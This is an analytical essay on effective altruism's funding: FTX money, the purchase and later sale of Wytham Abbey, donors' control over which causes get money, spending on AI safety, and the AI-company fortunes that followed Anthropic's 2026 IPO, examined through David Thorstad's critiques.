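Future Perfect, a section of the news site Vox, had taken money from Bankman-Fried. Vox's *How effective altruism let Sam Bankman-Fried happen* (2022) defends this, given what the staff knew then, because they had little reason to believe that the money was ill-gotten. It adds that the money was welcome because employment in US newsrooms had fallen by 26% between 2008 and 2020. For most grantees, ignorance is a reasonable defence. Leading investors had valued FTX at $32 billion in January 2022, and they had more money at stake and a better chance of seeing the accounts than a small charity did.

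Time magazine reported in March 2023 that former colleagues of Sam Bankman-Fried had warned several of the movement's leaders, beginning in 2018, about his honesty and his management of Alameda. FTX didn't open until 2019, so the early warnings could not have been about theft from its customers. Effective Ventures later said that an outside law firm had found no evidence that anyone at the organization knew of the fraud. But leaders who had heard such warnings had good reason to ask who sat on FTX's board and who could overrule its founder, and the answers would have been worrying even if they revealed no crime.

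MacAskill wrote that he had trusted Bankman-Fried. Later, in *William MacAskill's Shortform*, he said he had become more wary of a high-trust culture and wanted strong governance, so that people wouldn't have to rely so much on judging leaders' characters. This seems the right lesson for grantees as well. A charity can't audit a cryptocurrency exchange, but it can keep reserves and wait for the cash to arrive before hiring, which helps protect it even if nobody realizes the donor is lying.

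### Wytham Abbey

No FTX money went into the house. Open Philanthropy paid for most of it, and Owen Cotton-Barratt, who proposed the project, and his wife committed a small part of the costs to show that they had "skin in the game". A connection to FTX was easy to assume because news of the purchase spread on social media in December 2022, a few weeks after FTX collapsed.

Reports of the price vary between £15 million and £17 million, apparently because they measure different things. The seller had asked for £15 million in 2021, so this is roughly the price of the house. Civil Society gives £17 million as the total funding from Open Philanthropy, and the difference probably went on repairs and other costs of setting up the venue. (One Forum commenter put stamp duty at £2 million, but English charities are usually exempt when they buy a building for charitable use.)

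Claire Zabel, who investigated the grant for Open Philanthropy, explained the decision on the Forum. When her team surveyed about 200 people involved or interested in longtermist work, many said that in-person events had strongly influenced them. Open Philanthropy was already supporting dozens of such events a year, and a permanent venue near Oxford would save on rent and make them easier to organise. When it committed the funds in November 2021, it also had more money than it could easily spend and few people to assess grants, so it was experimenting with funding projects by default if they were ready to start and fitted its priorities.

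Zabel's team reasoned mainly that the charity could resell the house, so they put its real cost in the low millions of dollars, well below the purchase price. They accepted that the investment might lose money, but thought it unlikely to lose most of its value.

Critics objected to more than the price. *Reflections on Wytham Abbey*, a Forum post from January 2023, complained that nobody had publicly explained the reasoning for the purchase, although effective altruists had long demanded transparency and efficiency from other charities. Without an explanation, readers could judge the purchase only by how much they already trusted the people involved. Open Philanthropy normally published grants within three months of the first payment, but a backlog had delayed this one. Zabel later regretted that her team had considered how the purchase would reflect on Open Philanthropy but had thought too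 little about the wider movement.

Others noticed that Zabel sat on the board of Effective Ventures, the charity that received the grant. A commenter called Jack, who had twelve years' experience in charities, was astonished that someone could assess a grant of more than £10 million to an organisation she helped to govern. He thought another member of staff should have done it. Jason thought the conflict was mild, since Zabel gained nothing personally and was in effect Open Philanthropy's representative on the board. Her inside knowledge may also have helped her to assess the grant. Jack agreed that nobody had acted in bad faith, but he thought organisations in the movement repeatedly tolerated conflicts that others would avoid. His concern looks well founded given the Charity Commission's findings about Effective Ventures and FTX.

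One defender of the purchase, who led an organisation sponsoring a similar venue near Prague, compared the row to a committee quickly approving a nuclear reactor and then arguing for hours about a bicycle shed. He argued that anyone can have an opinion about a manor house, but few people can judge the much larger sums that go into AI research. A critic answered that the way someone builds a bicycle shed is evidence of how they would build a reactor. Other defenders pointed out that Open Philanthropy could have given far more to malaria charities for years and had decided against it, so cancelling this purchase would not have led it to fund more bed nets.

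Effective Ventures put the house up for sale in 2024, because its main funders had less money to spend and no longer thought the venue worth supporting. The asking price was again £15 million. The charity cut the guide price in 2025 on the advice of property experts, and completed the sale that November for £5.95 million. In the comments on *Reflections on Wytham Abbey*, one defender had predicted that the charity would get back at least half its money even in the worst market conditions, but it got back about 40%. A sceptic there had warned that a luxurious property might never find a buyer at the original price.

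The loss on the house was about £9 million ($12 million). If the "low millions" in the original estimate meant $4 million, the venue cost three times as much as planned, and the events had to be three times as valuable to justify it. The $12 million could have saved more than 2,000 lives at the $5,500 per life that Bouchard uses. The full cost was higher, because £15 million invested at 5% would have earned nearly £3 million over the same period. Effective Ventures promised the proceeds to high-impact charities. It then decided to use some for its own general costs, and its chief executive, Rob Gledhill, explained that he considered Effective Ventures a high-impact charity.

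A bad result doesn't prove that the decision was wasteful. The buyers could not have foreseen the collapse of FTX, and Open Philanthropy later judged that the team had run the venue well. But they could have foreseen that a fifteenth-century manor house would be hard to sell quickly, and that they were most likely to need to sell it when funding was short. The cost estimate depended on the resale value, so these risks deserved more attention than they seem to have received.

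Jason had suggested a "community co-pay" to guard against this kind of mistake. A large donor would only match what small and medium donors had chosen to give to conferences and other projects that benefit the movement's own members. He thought billionaires were poorly placed to judge such spending because they rely on advice from insiders, who enjoy going to conferences in manor houses. Thorstad liked the proposal. It would not have worked perfectly for Wytham Abbey, because the people who benefit most from such a venue may be newcomers with little money. But if ordinary members had been unwilling to give even a few hundred thousand pounds for a manor house rather than malaria nets, Open Philanthropy would have had a useful warning before it committed £17 million.

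## How do donors shape priorities, including longtermism and AI safety?

A co-pay would give ordinary members some say over conferences and venues, but they would still have little over which causes get the movement's money, the subject of Part 7. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats donor discretion as part of what philanthropy is: donors choose whether to give, how much, to what, and often how the recipient uses the gift. In the discussion that Asterisk published, Reich gives the example of Bill Gates, who watched a documentary about a foreign social-studies curriculum while exercising, liked it, and decided to launch a pilot in the United States. Reich said that he also has ideas about education when he exercises, but doesn't have Gates's money.

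Donors' freedom to choose causes is especially awkward for effective altruists, who in theory use reason and evidence to select them rather than leaving the choice to a few donors. Thorstad looks at history to see how rich donors tend to use this freedom.

### Rome and the Gilded Age

Thorstad compares today's donors with Roman donors during the empire's conversion to Christianity, and with the industrialists of the American Gilded Age in the late nineteenth century. *How St. Augustine replaced philanthropy with charity* (Mirus, 2015) summarises the account of the historian Peter Brown, a leading authority on the Roman case. People in Roman cities expected nobles to pay for buildings, games and festivals, but did not think the rich had a special obligation to the poor. Such gifts marked the donor as a lover of his home town, according to Philanthropy Roundtable's *Imperial Might vs. Widow's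 Mite*. Augustine and other Christians worked to change what the rich thought a gift was for.

The Roman nobles who paid for theatres gave to what their culture admired, probably without first finding that theatres did more good than bread. Effective altruists could reply that they want to break this habit, so the Roman case is a warning about how strong it is, not proof that they share it.

The Gilded Age is a closer comparison, because its industrialists brought their methods as well as their tastes to philanthropy. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) describes how Rockefeller and Carnegie built bureaucratic institutions to attack the root causes of social problems, and how technology donors a century later preferred data and risk-taking. Thorstad thinks philanthropists tend to favour the views and practices that made them successful, even when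 they move into fields that work quite differently, and he doubts that this is healthy.

One reason for doubt is that businesses get feedback that foundations don't. In *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*, his 2025 interview with Haimes for Into AI Safety, Thorstad said that people learn from markets when they are doing the wrong thing, whereas in philanthropy "everybody tells you what you want to hear".

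Coefficient Giving's "hits-based" grants are hard to judge by their results, although Thorstad doesn't mention them in his summary of Part 7. Berger told the Asterisk audience that the grantmaker models this work on venture capital, where perhaps 1% of the bets produce the value of the whole portfolio. A venture capitalist eventually learns which companies were hits, because someone buys them or they go public. A successful grant for AI policy research has no market price. If a funder makes 100 grants, each with an independent 1% chance of being a hit, there is a 37% chance that none of them will be. Even a sound strategy will therefore often produce no hits, and it would be hard to tell from a bad one.

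Berger agreed that much of philanthropy has "painfully weak feedback loops". He praised GiveWell for using health surveys to check the effect of nets it had helped to distribute, but funders cannot use surveys to check whether a grant has made human extinction less likely.

### The institutional critique

The institutional critique is the objection that effective altruists neglect changes to political and economic institutions. A supporter of the critique might say that malaria nets treat a symptom of poverty rather than its causes. Effective altruists answered in detail, but Thorstad found much of the response unsympathetic. He attributes the response to donors' reluctance to think ill of the system that made them rich.

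Chappell objected to this as psychologising and wanted an argument for a specific alternative. In the Forum thread on Thorstad's post, he said he had never seen the critics name the policies they wanted and give evidence that these would work. He also doubted that the critics cared much about systemic change. The philosopher Alice Crary and her co-authors had complained that funders preferred research on meat substitutes to sanctuaries for rescued animals. Meat substitutes might replace livestock farming altogether, while a sanctuary helps only the animals that live in it.

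Jacobine replied with links to four of Thorstad's earlier posts. Another commenter, David Mathers, went through them and found little that a grantmaker could act on. He did like one argument, that mass movements against oppression have done a lot of good in the past, so it would be a bit suspicious if they had suddenly stopped doing good. But this doesn't help a donor decide which movement to fund. Chappell is right that Part 7, at least as Thorstad summarises it, gives no reason to prefer any particular reform.

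Jason had defended bringing up conflicts of interest, but he wasn't convinced that Moskovitz and Tuna personally had a significant one over anti-capitalist causes. He found the argument stronger for billionaires as a class. He would have the same worry if professors controlled most philanthropic money, because they might overlook the faults of universities.

Thorstad also gave examples of decisions that outsiders can't easily check. Effective altruists publish little of their evidence on biological risks, for fear of helping attackers, and he had asked for it privately without success. Good Ventures had put tens of millions of dollars into Effective Ventures' projects, and outsiders lacked the information to judge whether that was wise. Good Ventures had also recently withdrawn from some areas of animal welfare without explaining the decision very well. In cases like these, critics know too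 little to argue about the merits first, as Chappell wants them to.

Mathers agreed with Jason that the donors' degree of control needs defending, but he doubted it had made the movement more conservative. Open Philanthropy had funded work against mass incarceration and somewhat left-leaning work on macroeconomic policy when few effective altruists were interested in either. He guessed that the donors had pulled the movement to the left on several issues.

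This counts against a simple conservative bias. It is weaker evidence against the bias Thorstad describes, which protects the systems that made donors rich, because shorter prison sentences don't threaten the value of Facebook shares. Work on wealth taxes or on breaking up technology companies would be a better test. Berger was frank in telling Asterisk's audience that tax relief on donated shares creates a large "plutocratic" bias, since that relief benefits donors like his. But a grantmaker risks much less by saying this than by funding a campaign to repeal the relief.

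### Who pays for AI safety, and why

In the latest tally of AI safety funding, made for Into AI Safety, Haimes estimated that Open Philanthropy gave $136 million of the roughly $180 million total in 2024. An earlier blog post had put the total at $111 million, more than half of it from Open Philanthropy. Haimes checked the post against Open Philanthropy's own records and found that it had given about 40% more in its main AI category than the post reported, and had also funded several AI safety groups under another category. That year, Open Philanthropy gave roughly twice as much to global health as to AI safety, and private investors put $150 billion into AI.

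Berger's general reason for Coefficient's priorities is that markets and elections neglect some of those who matter most, such as poor people abroad, farm animals, and people who would move to a city if it built more housing. Longtermists say much the same about future generations, and also appeal to how many future people there could be.

In *David Thorstad*, an episode of Pierson and Gibert's bioethics podcast, Thorstad explained that argument with a calculation by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. If a billion people live on Earth at any one time for a billion years, that is 10<sup>18</sup> years of life, or about 10<sup>16</sup> lives. If someone can raise the chance of this future by a millionth of 1%, or 10<sup>−8</sup>, the expected gain is 100 million lives, more than any malaria programme could save.

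Thorstad objects that the small number implies a very large change. To have even a 10<sup>−8</sup> chance of surviving a billion years, or ten million centuries, humanity would need an average extinction risk of about two in a million per century. Many effective altruists think this century's risk is above one in ten. On that estimate, risk would have to fall by a factor of at least 50,000 and stay that low.

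He also argues that reducing risk now is less valuable when the level of risk is high. With a constant 20% risk per century, humanity can expect to survive four more centuries (0.8 ÷ 0.2). Removing all of this century's risk raises that to five. The extra century would include an enormous number of lives, but far fewer than 10<sup>16</sup>.

Longtermists can avoid this result if the present is unusually dangerous and risk will soon drop and stay very low. According to Thorstad, the most popular reason for expecting this is that superintelligent AI will protect humanity if it doesn't destroy it. He thinks this reason depends on the singularity hypothesis that AI will improve at an accelerating rate until it is far more intelligent than people, and he finds the case for that hypothesis weak. He made these arguments before the rapid AI progress of 2026, which gives readers a reason to take fast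 improvement more seriously than he did but doesn't affect his arithmetic.

Thorstad told Haimes that effective altruists and similar groups had redirected hundreds of millions of dollars a year, "if not billions", to AI safety from work that saves lives for about $5,000 each. The lower figure is roughly in line with Haimes's tally, but billions would far exceed it. It is also uncertain how much of the money would otherwise have gone to malaria nets.

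### Did the money make the consensus?

Critics of this spending may be claiming that donors chose the cause, that donors' money shaped what researchers believe, or that the researchers are wrong. These claims need different evidence. Thorstad makes versions of all three without separating them in this way.

Donors clearly contributed a lot to the rapid growth of AI safety. Open Philanthropy increased its grants for global catastrophic risks by 700% between 2019 and 2022, according to Pierson and Gibert. It is less clear that donors chose the cause. Thorstad begins his explanation of the turn to longtermism with philosophers' arguments about the size of the future. He adds that longtermism grew out of transhumanism, a movement long interested in space and advanced technology. A growing share of effective altruists had also favoured causes such as AI risk since 2015. Donors probably sped up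 the spread of an idea that was already gaining support.

Thorstad claims that when very large funders enter a small research field, everyone starts saying what the funders want to hear. He thinks these funders have also narrowed the meaning of "AI safety" to existential risk, which leaves less money and attention for fraud, deepfakes and military uses of AI. Pierson was sceptical, because she had seen plenty of jobs and grants in AI ethics that had nothing to do with extinction. Thorstad replied that such work got him hired at Vanderbilt, but that one kind of work could still be harming the other even though both exist.

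A funder can change the balance of opinion in a field without changing anyone's mind, by hiring people who already agree with it. One test of Thorstad's claim, which he does not propose, would be to compare the views of AI researchers who depend on these donors with those of equally expert researchers who have secure salaries from elsewhere. A difference wouldn't prove that money had biased anyone, since people who worry about AI are more likely to apply for the grants. Finding no difference would make Thorstad's claim look much weaker.

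The donors fund some of their critics. Thorstad told Haimes that effective altruists had provided most of the funding for his Oxford job, and that he had received money from Open Philanthropy and held a grant from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, another funder of AI safety work. Pierson and Gibert started their podcast with an effective altruist grant, and Asterisk receives money from Coefficient Giving. This suggests that the funders tolerate disagreement, but it also means some of the people best placed to criticise them have taken their money.

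AI could be dangerous even if donors paid for the consensus that it is. The value of spending on AI safety depends heavily on the size of the risk, even if we count only people alive today and so don't assume longtermism. At Thorstad's figure of 0.00002%, eliminating the risk completely would save about 1,600 lives in expectation. Malaria charities could save as many for $9 million, at $5,500 each, so $180 million a year for AI safety would be far too much. But if the risk is 1% and a year's spending reduces it by a thousandth, that spending saves about 82,000 lives in expectation, which would cost malaria charities $450 million. Someone could therefore accept everything Thorstad says about donors' influence and still think donors had spent too little on AI safety.

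### The AI fortunes of 2026

Thorstad wrote Part 7 two years before Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, went public in November 2026. Applying his argument to the new AI donors therefore goes beyond what he wrote.

About half of the estimated $400 billion in AI philanthropic assets belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, and most of the rest belongs to people connected with Anthropic. Berger thought donors might spend about 10% of the total a year, which would be $40 billion, or about five times what the Gates Foundation spends. Reich told the same Asterisk audience that even in earlier waves of new wealth, the rich had tended to give only 1% or 1.5% a year. At that rate, the new donors would give $4 billion to $6 billion a year.

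Anthropic's part of the money comes through several channels. The values in the table use the closing price of $87.64 on 23 November, with share counts and estimates from *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) and *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026).

| Channel | Approximate value | Who decides | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | $74 billion | Anthropic, which owns the fund | No timetable for giving |
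| Employees' pledges and the company's matching gifts | $70 billion | Probably the employees | Many can't sell or give most of their shares until spring 2027 |
| Pledges by the seven founders to give away 80% of their shares | $118 billion | The founders | Not legally binding |

The founders can give away nearly all of this wealth and still keep their influence over the company. Together they control 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, and Sataua reports that each can keep a say in those votes with as little as 2% of their original shares. However, a separate trust can appoint most of the board.

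Anthropic has even more discretion over its fund than a private foundation would. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) explains that the company chose a wholly owned company over a charity so that it could switch between forms of giving. It rules out using the fund's shares for lobbying or political donations, and suggests that the money might go to nonprofits or directly to particular groups of people. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026) reports that Anthropic had not disclosed who would oversee the fund when it announced the plan in October.

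Having more donors should make many charities more independent. Anthropic has about 5,300 employees, so an animal welfare group that loses one donor's support could try several others. The head of Wild Animal Initiative, which funds research on wild animals, told Pollard that effective altruists had learned not to rely too heavily on any one funder, and he expected midsize donors to play an outsize role.

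AI safety researchers would gain less, because so many of their possible funders own shares in the same few companies. If AI shares crashed, those funders would all have less to give at the same time, much as FTX's grantees all lost their money together. Even the older funders have ties to these companies. Moskovitz invested early in Anthropic, and in 2025 he and Tuna moved their stake into a nonprofit so that they wouldn't profit personally.

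The donors also share a financial interest in what the research finds. Suppose a researcher makes a convincing case for a law that would slow AI development and cut Anthropic's share price by 10%. The law would cost the Public Benefit Fund $7.4 billion, about 40 times what all donors spent on AI safety in 2024. Even a completely selfless donor would have a reason to resist the researcher's conclusion, since the lost money could have paid for malaria nets. This conflict of interest is more direct than any that Moskovitz faces over Facebook.

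Many of the donors may also think alike. In *Effective Altruism's big payday*, Stock (2026) retells a former employee's story that an interviewer for the job asked whether he would pledge two-thirds of his equity to charity. He was unsure whether the job depended on his answer. If the company has tended to hire people with similar views about giving and AI, thousands of donors could make much the same choices.

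There is some evidence that Anthropic will support work that could restrict it. In 2026 it gave $40 million to Public First Action, a bipartisan group that campaigns for AI safeguards. But a company can support safeguards it expects to meet and still be reluctant to pay for research arguing that it should stop building more powerful models.

Donors could reduce their financial conflict of interest by selling their shares when the rules allow and investing the proceeds elsewhere. Selling would also protect grantees from a fall in one company's share price, but it wouldn't change what the donors believe about AI. Donors could also give the money to grantmakers with no stake in AI and let them choose which research to fund.
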